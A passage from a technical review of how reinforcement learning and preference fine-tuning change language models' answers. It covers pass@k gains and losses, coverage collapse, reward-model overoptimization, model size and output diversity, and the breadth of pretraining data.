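By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained by distillation (on solutions written by a stronger model), solved more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. A network of that size can therefore learn to solve problems outside the base model's range.

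### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@k is averaged over problems, so a change in it can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore compared models problem by problem. They counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did. They drew up to 8,192 answers per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other tests, which covered science, programming, logic and factual questions.

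| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. Chance alone wouldn't produce this imbalance. If the starting and trained models each solve a problem once in 8,192 tries on average, each has a 63% chance of solving it within 8,192 samples, so the problem is equally likely to count as gained or lost, with a 23% chance of each.

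But the starting models also solved more problems than they failed on, so training could lose more than it could gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2's starting model solved 2,563 problems and failed on 841. After training, the model failed on 7% of the problems it had solved before and solved 6% of those it had failed on. The gains were few partly because the starting model had already solved most of the problems, and the rest were presumably the hardest.

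The trained models improved most on problems that both models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL was right on 96% of first attempts and its starting model on 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task that asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts. Wu and colleagues accepted the starting model's answers in many alternative formats, so these gains are less likely to come only from learning the expected format.

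Gains can also disappear with further training. In a run that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 on an olympiad set at step 30. By step 300, the gains had fallen to 5 and the losses had risen to 61.

In another experiment, two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were trained on the same dataset, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 36.0% for the supervised model. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.2%, fewer than the base model (63.2%) or the supervised model (66.9%). Across six benchmarks, DAPO reduced the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on four, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it on none. The supervised model was trained on worked solutions from an outside source, whereas the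 DAPO model learned only from its own solutions.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even on questions that aren't multiple choice, because math problems are usually graded only on the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a pass@1024 of 64%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains why base models seem to catch up. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K answers has both a correct result and correct reasoning. They used another language model to judge the reasoning and confirmed by hand that its judgments were reliable. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat its base model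 at every K they tested, up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked solutions by hand. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small and come from a different model, so they don't refute the results of the stricter measure, but they show that the base model's rare correct answers often came from sound reasoning.

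Programming is a useful cross-check because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck, but the evidence conflicts. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained models on programming problems too. Wen and colleagues cite another study in which the trained model kept its lead on recent problems.

They also explain how a reward that looks only at answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.26. In a large group of samples, GRPO then gives solutions with sound reasoning an average value of +1.46 and those with faulty reasoning −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. In general, the average values are

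$$\frac{(1-p_c)(a-b)}{s} \quad\text{for sound reasoning}, \qquad -\frac{p_c\,(a-b)}{s} \quad\text{for faulty reasoning},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $a$ and $b$ are the chances that sound and faulty reasoning lead to the right answer, and $s$ is the reward spread.

This result is compatible with premise 1, because the training favours sound solutions that the model already samples. The stricter measure changes the conclusion about losses more than the one about gains. If the base model had only guessed the right answers to some of the problems that the trained model no longer solves, training narrowed the range of good answers less than pass@k suggests. The trained model's higher CoT-Pass@K at 1,024 attempts doesn't show that the base model would fail with many more attempts.

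### Replacing 4% of the tokens

Another way to find out what training adds is to give parts of it to the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They ran both models side by side on the same partial answer. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, they inserted the trained model's choice. Everywhere else they sampled from the base model. The combination reached 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH500, recovery was similarly high for this pair, for a larger Qwen3 model and for Llama-3.2-3B.

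A few simpler changes recovered less:

| Change to the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Begin every answer with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| The trained model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The opening word alone accounts for 35% of the gain, because the trained model begins its answers with it and the base model tends to continue differently after it. The trained model's later choices add more than the opening does. Zhang and colleagues also sampled whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, which favours answers that were already likely. This helped a little on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME, so on the hard problems training did more than amplify the base model's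 most likely answers.

The base model generated 96% of the tokens in these successful answers, so it could already carry out most of the steps, which partly supports premise 1. But it did not find the critical positions by itself, since the method uses the trained model at every step.

Changing only a few tokens can also move a model far from the base model. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them replacements. Any token other than the base model's top choice has a probability of at most one half, so each replacement adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. The total is at least 170 nats, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Many of the replacements may be harmless differences in wording, but the base model would practically never make all 250 by chance.

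The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. Drawing each whole answer at random from either the base model or the trained model, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, also solved only about 61%. At least some of the coverage lost in training therefore does not have to be lost to reach the trained model's accuracy.

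### Learning from answers that are almost never sampled

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked how rare an answer can be before training fails to make it common. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. The reward was 1 if another language model judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set.

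On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the other two models by 13 and 14 points. Before training, the researchers had sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among questions that a model at first got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, later success depended strongly on how often the right answer had appeared in those samples:

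| Correct answers among 128 samples before training | Share of questions answered correctly after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Premise 1 predicts this, although an answer that never appeared in 128 samples could still become the model's first choice. After training, the model did as well in one or two attempts as it had in 16 or 32 before, and the gap between the trained and untrained model had mostly closed by 256 attempts. Training seems to have made it easier for the model to retrieve facts it had stored but rarely gave.

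Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equally large sets of questions and found that the hardest questions helped most. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples produced 83% of the gain from the full dataset, compared with 31% for questions the model had answered correctly at least half the time. Training samples each question repeatedly, so it can find correct answers that the initial test missed. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of not appearing in 128 samples, but a 63% chance of appearing in 200 more. When it appears, training rewards it, which makes it more likely to appear again.

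Training helped little when the starting models rarely gave correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions where the models started at 4% to 5%, training brought no meaningful improvement. When the researchers accepted only exact matches with the reference answer on Natural Questions, correct answers became much rarer and Llama's gain shrank from 16 points to 2.

If every sampled answer to a problem fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply a training signal for such problems. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher, mostly to problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and continued with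 GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

Mean pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025.

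The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can go beyond the starting model's range. The study also doesn't include a comparison with a model given only the teacher's solutions. Its numbers need caution too, because the reported counts of unsolved problems don't match the pass@256 percentages and some starting scores are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 within 256 attempts, while Wu and colleagues measured 83.3% for a much smaller DeepSeek model. A limit on answer length may have lowered the starting scores by cutting off solutions. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish within the limit.

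### Coverage collapse and reference resets

A rare answer can become common only if training doesn't make it rarer first. In the earlier example with four answers, REINFORCE raised the best answer's probability more slowly than that of a mediocre one. The coverage-collapse theorem by Huang, Jiang and colleagues is about a worse case, in which the best answer's own probability falls. Suppose a prompt has an excellent answer with a reward of 1, a good one with 0.9 and a bad one with 0:

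| | Excellent | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Starting probability | 17% | 73% | 10% |
| Reward minus the mean of 0.827 | 0.173 | 0.073 | −0.827 |
| Probability × difference | 0.029 | 0.053 | −0.083 |
| Initial change in log-probability | −0.006 | +0.018 | −0.118 |

The good answer gets a larger push than the excellent one (fourth row) because the model gives it four times as often. As the good answer becomes more likely, both the excellent and bad answers become less likely, while the mean reward rises throughout.

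In this small example, the decline ends once the bad answer has almost gone. In the problems behind the theorem, it lasts much longer. If $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall from the best possible mean reward, the probability of an optimal answer falls from at least one in six to

$$p_{\min} = e^{-\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})},$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". The number of steps until the model stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is at least proportional to $1/(p_{\min}\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ for a given learning rate. Making $\varepsilon$ four times smaller roughly doubles the exponent, so if $p_{\min}$ was one in a thousand, it becomes about one in a million.

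Training stalls because an answer's influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability. The reward stays on a long plateau below the maximum, which a developer could easily mistake for the limit of the starting model. In theory the model eventually recovers, but this may take far more steps than any real training run could include.

A KL penalty towards the starting model acts too late to preserve coverage. In the gradient, the penalty works like an extra reward of $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer an answer has become. With $\beta = 0.01$, an answer that has become a thousand times rarer gets an extra reward of only 0.07, while its influence on the gradient has shrunk about a thousandfold. The penalty would act sooner with a larger $\beta$, but to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, $\beta$ has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$. An experiment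 by Yue and colleagues also doesn't support the idea that a weak penalty preserves coverage. With $\beta = 0.001$, pass@1 was about the same as without a penalty, and pass@128 was much lower.

Periodically resetting the reference avoids this conflict, because it allows a strong penalty at every stage without holding the model near its starting point. Each stage changes the model too little for the gradient to drive down the probability of the best answer. If a stage reaches its exact solution, the best answer can't lose probability, because no other answer gets a larger multiplier. In the example above, with $\beta = 1$, each exact stage raises the odds of the excellent answer over the good one by 11%, and after 60 stages the model gives the excellent answer 99% of the time.

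With exact solutions, t stages at $\beta$ end at the same distribution as a single run at $\beta/t$. Resets therefore make it practical for gradient steps to reach a solution that the weakly penalized objective already had, but they don't make new answers possible. The earlier bound on the gain for a given KL divergence still holds, but nothing now keeps the total divergence from the starting model small, so the starting model no longer sets a fixed limit on the result. It still affects how much sampling training needs, because training has to sample a rare answer before it can reinforce it.

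ProRL used both a KL penalty and periodic resets, yet Wu and colleagues still counted more than three problems lost for each one gained. This suggests that resets don't guarantee broad coverage on new problems. It doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory is about optimal answers to the training prompts, while the count comes from other problems and a training recipe with several other components.

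### Which findings apply to preference fine-tuning

These limits probably apply to preference fine-tuning too, because even these longer and less constrained runs mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already give. A preference run might lose fewer of the starting model's good answers because it is shorter, and the losses in mathematics grew with longer training.

The successes with very rare answers are less likely to carry over, because they depend on a reward that scores a good answer highly when it appears. A learned reward model is least reliable on these rare answers. If it gives a high score to a bad one, training will make that answer common just as efficiently as it would a good one. The factual-recall study used a language model as the judge, and the judge's agreement with human annotators rose from 89% before training to 95% after, so the trained models do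 not seem to have exploited its errors. But judging whether a short factual answer is correct is much easier than judging whether an essay is good.

That study also has the only direct result for a preference method. DPO on fixed pairs raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5 points for the three models, compared with 16.2, 14.1 and 12.7 points for GRPO. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to sampling during training, which can produce correct answers that a fixed set of pairs doesn't include. The study tested one DPO recipe on one kind of task, and preference training that keeps sampling new answers could do better.

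Coverage collapse may be more relevant to learned rewards than to checkers. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a single prompt, the mean reward is the probability of a correct answer, so the mean can't rise while correct answers as a whole become rarer. The theorem needs intermediate rewards, such as the 0.9 in the example, and reward models routinely give these. A model tuned on preferences could therefore converge on a common, fairly good style of answer while better ones disappear. But the theorem defines the best answer by the reward used in training. If that reward overrates a rare answer, losing the answer does no harm, and resets that bring it back would make the model worse.

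## How model size changes the candidates and the gain

A larger model usually gives better answers before any fine-tuning, but this doesn't show how varied its candidates are or how much preference fine-tuning will improve its answers. Variety and gain need separate evidence, because one can rise with size while the other falls.

### Variety before and after fine-tuning

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Each model wrote many stories beginning with "Once upon a time". A judge model gave every story a one-word label for each of eight features, such as its genre, its location and the name of its main character. The researchers computed the entropy of each feature's labels and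 averaged the eight values.

In both families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, had already found such a decline in tuned models. Springer and colleagues also tried prompts meant to increase variety, such as asking for several different stories in one response. These prompts raised the entropy, but not to the base models' level. Larger tuned models still wrote less varied stories, except that Llama's entropy stayed about the same at every size when it wrote several stories in one response.

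Their explanation is that larger models more closely fit the supervised fine-tuning data, whose example answers cover a narrower range of content than the pretraining text. In their own training runs, models that gave held-out fine-tuning answers a higher probability wrote less varied stories, and adding fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They also fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories with 5, 14 or 48 topics, and the model wrote less varied stories when the set had fewer topics.

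The released models are an imperfect guide to the starting models of preference fine-tuning, because some developers had already tuned them on preferences. Meta used DPO on Llama 3, for example. The models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves had only supervised fine-tuning, and their story entropies show a weaker pattern:

| Parameters | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Drop |
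|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 1.68 |

Here the fine-tuned models' outputs are about equally varied at every size. The drop in variety is larger for the two bigger models mainly because their base models' outputs were more varied. Those base models were also trained on more text (20 and 50 billion tokens, against 12 billion for the smallest), so their extra variety may not come from size alone.

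*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) used other measures and found instead that larger models in a family generally had higher semantic diversity in both code and ordinary language, although their wording in ordinary language was slightly less varied. The study's main measure counts differences only among outputs of acceptable quality, which may explain much of the disagreement with the story experiment. A small model often fails to write a working program, so a larger one can produce more distinct programs that work, but almost any model can write an acceptable opening to a fairy tale.

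Banayeeanzade and colleagues also accounted for quality by measuring how many valid continuations a model keeps when a cutoff removes its less likely tokens. They tested nine sizes of Qwen-3, Llama-3 and Olmo-3. When 80% of the remaining tokens had to be valid, the models kept only a small share of their valid continuations, and that share didn't rise steadily with size. The results are averaged over only three random positions and prompts, so they could miss a modest trend.

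The decline in the variety of tuned models' outputs is only indirect evidence that larger models have less to gain, because none of these metrics measures the reward spread.

### Smaller gains against the same reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared the gains of starting models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the pairs for training smaller reward models. They then optimized both starting models against the same small reward model, using PPO and best-of-N, and tracked the gold score.

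The larger model started with a higher gold score but improved less before reaching its peak. This happened with reward models of both 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Both starting models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so by that measure the larger one did not exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. The difference in gain was clearest under best-of-N, which involves no training, so slow learning can't be the whole explanation.

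Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range, starting from GLM models with 9, about 32 and about 200 billion parameters. They trained reward models on both preferences and correctness labels, and measured the average gain on tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest starting model to 1.9 for the largest. The gain also fell as the starting model grew when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

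Less room for improvement could explain this decline only if the largest model started with very high scores. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 32% on these tests before training. If training closed the same share of the gap to 100% in both models, the largest would need to have started at about 71%. If training raised the log-odds of success equally, the largest would need to have started at about 88%. Both figures are high for a 2024 model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

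### Choosing among a model's own answers

An experiment in *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each mathematics problem from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model then scored its own answers, and the researchers kept those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. It measures how much a model could gain by selecting with its own judgement.

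The gap in percentage points showed no clear trend with size. The relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement, did increase. When models explained their reasoning and gave a score from 1 to 10, it grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The two versions of the gap can easily move in opposite directions:

| | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers kept | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
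|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 50% | 60% | 10 | 20% |
| Larger model | 90% | 94% | 4 | 40% |

(The relative gaps assume that every problem is equally hard.) An increasing relative gap is therefore consistent with the smaller gains that Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues found in larger models.

Models with little pretraining compute mostly gained nothing from selecting among their own answers. These included the 0.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, but also Llama-2 7B, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the lack of gain. Their candidates contained both right and wrong answers, but the models usually couldn't distinguish between them.

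On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 7B was right 2% of the time and selection didn't help. Qwen-2 72B was right 9% of the time, and selection added 17 percentage points. On factual questions from Natural Questions, selection added less than one point at any size, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognize the right answer either.

Song and colleagues also had one model judge another's answers. The gap shrank as the answering model grew and the judge stayed fixed, but widened when the judge grew instead. They attribute the shrinking gap, which resembles the results with fixed reward models, to the larger model's errors being harder to detect.

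### Later results

Newer experiments don't support a simple rule that larger models gain less. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then applied verifiable-reward training to checkpoints of each until it converged. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model did better before and after this training, but it didn't gain more over its own base. The comparison is unusually clean because the pretraining data was the same and the verifiable-reward training ran to convergence.

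At the lower end of the size range, a bigger model can gain more. *Technical Report* (2025) fine-tuned models for the programming language Q and found that GRPO typically lowered the pass rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter model but improved the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Poor coverage would explain this if the small model almost never wrote a correct program. The report itself suggests more generally that a model this small may lack the capacity to benefit.

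Larger models can also benefit from better preference fine-tuning. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), selecting training prompts with a smaller model significantly improved a larger model's results. This result compares two ways of tuning the larger model, so it doesn't show whether that model gained more or less than the smaller one.

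Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the closest recent test of preference fine-tuning in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using DPO on fresh pairs of each model's own stories. A 4-billion-parameter judge model picked the better story in each pair. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing.

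When the training judge gave its verdicts without written reasoning, the best ratings were 1013 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1488 for the 4-billion model and 1736 for the 8-billion model. But the 8-billion model probably wrote better stories than the 0.6-billion one before training, so these final ratings don't show which gained more.

With a judge that reasoned before its verdict, the larger models peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter model reached its highest rating at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter model at about step 320, while the two smaller models were still near their peaks when the recorded training ended at around step 460. Comparing the models at step 460 would understate the larger models' best gains. This pattern differs from the 2022 result, in which both sizes peaked after moving equally far from their starting points. However, the studies used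 different algorithms, and the number of training steps is not equivalent to KL divergence.

### Why a larger model might gain less

The smaller gains have at least three possible causes: a higher starting score, a reward model that is worse at distinguishing between the larger model's answers, or a narrower reward spread. A simple model of best-of-N separates the last two. Suppose the reward model's score for an answer is its true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed. Let $s$ be the spread of true quality over a starting model's candidates and $e$ the spread of the errors. The scores then have a spread of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and best-of-N raises the score by this amount times $m_N$, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Gao and colleagues prove that with such errors only the fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the increase in score is real. Multiplying the two gives

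$$\text{true gain} = m_N\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

For N = 16, where $m_N$ is 1.77, a narrower spread and a less reliable reward model have different effects:

| | $s$ | $e$ | Rise in score | True gain | True gain with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| Larger model, more similar candidates | 0.5 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Larger model, less reliable scores | 1 | 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.77 |

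Halving the spread in quality among the candidates reduces the true gain by more than two thirds, because the smaller differences are also harder to detect when the reward model's errors stay the same size. An unchanged reward model can therefore seem to get worse as the base model grows. If the scores themselves become less reliable, by contrast, the reported score rises more while the true gain shrinks.

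In the 2022 experiment, the difference between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both sizes. In the table, less reliable scores widen this difference from 1.25 to 3.16, while a narrower spread widens it only to 1.58. The result therefore fits a narrower spread better. This evidence is limited because it covers only two sizes and the calculation assumes that errors are independent of quality.

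Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate reward models instead. Better reward models do help when the starting model is fixed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest reward model gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. With the smallest, the score rose largely because answers became longer. Raychev and colleagues found a similar benefit for their 4-billion-parameter story writer. Its five best ratings averaged 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter one, when neither judge wrote out its reasoning.

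These experiments show that a better reward model increases the gain, but they don't show that mistakes in the reward explain why the gain shrinks as the starting model grows. If they did explain it, a better reward model should help larger starting models more than smaller ones. In Hou and colleagues' study, the gain shrank even with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which counts against this explanation, though a reward model of that size can still be inaccurate.

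A fixed reward model may also suit one starting model better than another, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 17 reward models in PPO training of Tulu 3 8B SFT. Reward models built from a different starting point often failed to improve the model, even when they scored well on the benchmark. If a study uses the same reward model for every size, a poor match could therefore look like an effect of size.

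If starting scores explain how much a model gains, a large and a small model should gain equally on prompts where their candidates have the same average quality. Right-or-wrong scoring can't fully separate this explanation from the one based on spread, because two models with the same success rate on a problem also have the same reward spread. The test needs graded scores, as in preference fine-tuning.

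If the larger model still gains less on such prompts, the next step is to select among the candidates with a more trustworthy reward, such as careful human ratings. If the difference then disappears, the original reward model probably caused it. If the difference remains, the larger model's candidates probably vary less in quality, which the same ratings would confirm directly.

A further experiment could change variety without changing size, using two models with 2.5 billion parameters that Springer and colleagues have made. One had ordinary pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For the other, they added short labels for topics, places and characters to the pretraining text. They left these labels out of the loss during supervised fine-tuning so that the model kept the variety it had learned in pretraining, and it wrote its own labels before each answer. The two models averaged 62.4% and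 62.3% on knowledge and reasoning tests, but story entropy was 6.88 for the ordinary model and 8.30 for the one with labels. Running the same preference fine-tuning on both would show whether the more varied model gains more. Human ratings would first have to confirm that its stories also differ more in quality and are about as good on average.

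## How the breadth of pretraining changes the candidates and the gain

Premise 4 covers both model size and the breadth of the pretraining text, which is the range of tasks, formats and solution styles in it. A collection of arithmetic problems with solutions in both prose and Python is broader than an equally long one with solutions only in prose. Breadth differs from the amount of data, since repeating every document doubles the token count without adding a style. It also differs from pretraining loss, the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the next token. Narrow text is often easier to predict, so a model can reach a low loss on it and still answer questions in only one way.

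With a fixed number of tokens, breadth also has a cost, because every added style leaves less text in the others.

### How a model inherits coverage from its data

Chen and colleagues, who proved that best-of-N needs coverage, also studied where coverage comes from. The target in their coverage profile, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, can be the pretraining data itself, in which case $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. Suppose that for each prompt a share p of the answers in the data is correct, and let the task's target consist of those correct answers in the same proportions. Leaving out the wrong answers multiplies the probability of each correct one by 1/p, so

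$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\text{task}) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{pN}(\text{data})}{p}.$$

If p is 10% and the model gives 1% of the answers in the data at most a tenth of their probability in the data, then $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ for the task is at most 10%. If p is only 1%, the bound for the same model is 100% at N = 1,000, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee weakens as good answers become rarer in the data, and disappears if the data contains none.

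The other requirement is that the model fits its data closely enough. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy, which is the pretraining loss summed over a whole answer. On fixed data, it differs only by a constant from the KL divergence between the data and the model. That divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the model, while the coverage profile is the share of answers for which this logarithm is at least $\log N$. For N above e, the two are related by

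$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi)}{\log(N/e)},$$

but the bound is very weak for long answers. An error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and about $10^{44}$ samples would then be needed to bring the limit down to 10%.

Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can be far better than this. In a simplified language model with d adjustable weights, trained on n answers, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most about d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the KL divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the answers. Next-token training improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, which they call the coverage principle. This happens because every training answer the model makes N times too rare lowers its log-likelihood by about $\log N$, so a model with many such answers can't be the one that fits the training data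 best. Also, an answer that is a billion times too rare counts the same in the coverage profile as one that is a thousand times too rare, but it adds more to the KL divergence.

For example, suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1% in the data's distribution. A training set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of not containing it, and the best-fitting model may then give it zero probability. In that case, the KL divergence is infinite even though only 0.1% of the target's answers lack coverage.

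A lower loss can therefore accompany worse best-of-N results. Suppose 99% of the solutions in the data follow a common style and 1% a rare one, and only the rare style works on a certain problem:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rare style | 0.01% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the data (nats) | 0.036 | 0.071 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ | 1% | 0 |
| Success with best-of-10 | 0.1% | 65% |

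Model A has the lower loss because it fits the common style better, but it almost never solves the problem.

Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch between KL divergence and coverage when they trained models on a graph-reasoning task. KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For small N, the two measures predicted best-of-N success about equally well, but for large N coverage was the better predictor. When they lengthened the problems, the final KL divergence rose in proportion and coverage stayed about the same.

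The checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence was also not the best for best-of-N. Chen and colleagues found better checkpoints with a tournament. For each pair, they counted a defeat for one checkpoint whenever the other gave an answer from the data at least N times as much probability. They chose the checkpoint whose highest number of defeats against any other checkpoint was lowest. A developer could use this method to choose a starting model.

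The main theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data exactly and that training finds the best fit. In the simplified model, ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce worse coverage when answers are long, though normalizing the gradients fixes this. The theorem also doesn't compare broad data with narrow data. It implies that a model will cover the styles in its data, but it doesn't show how many styles a developer should include.

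### Training on known mixtures

Developers rarely publish the pretraining data of the models that researchers use, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all the mixtures contained general mathematical text, plus one or more sets of solved problems:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million grade-school problems, each solved by a short Python function.
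- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, also solved in Python but with different formatting.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems solved in ordinary language.

The formats are easy to recognize, so the researchers could count how often a model used each one. They then trained the base models directly with PPO on GSM8K problems, using a verifiable reward.

In nearly every PPO run, one style took over and the others almost disappeared. Which style won depended on the size of the model:

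| Solved problems in the mixture | Winning style, 150 million parameters | Winning style, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 code | Not reported |

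The small model trained on all three sets switched to TinyGSM code within its first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose most. The accuracy of its most common answer among 64 samples rose by about five percentage points, but pass@64 fell towards the end. A stronger KL penalty preserved some solutions in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

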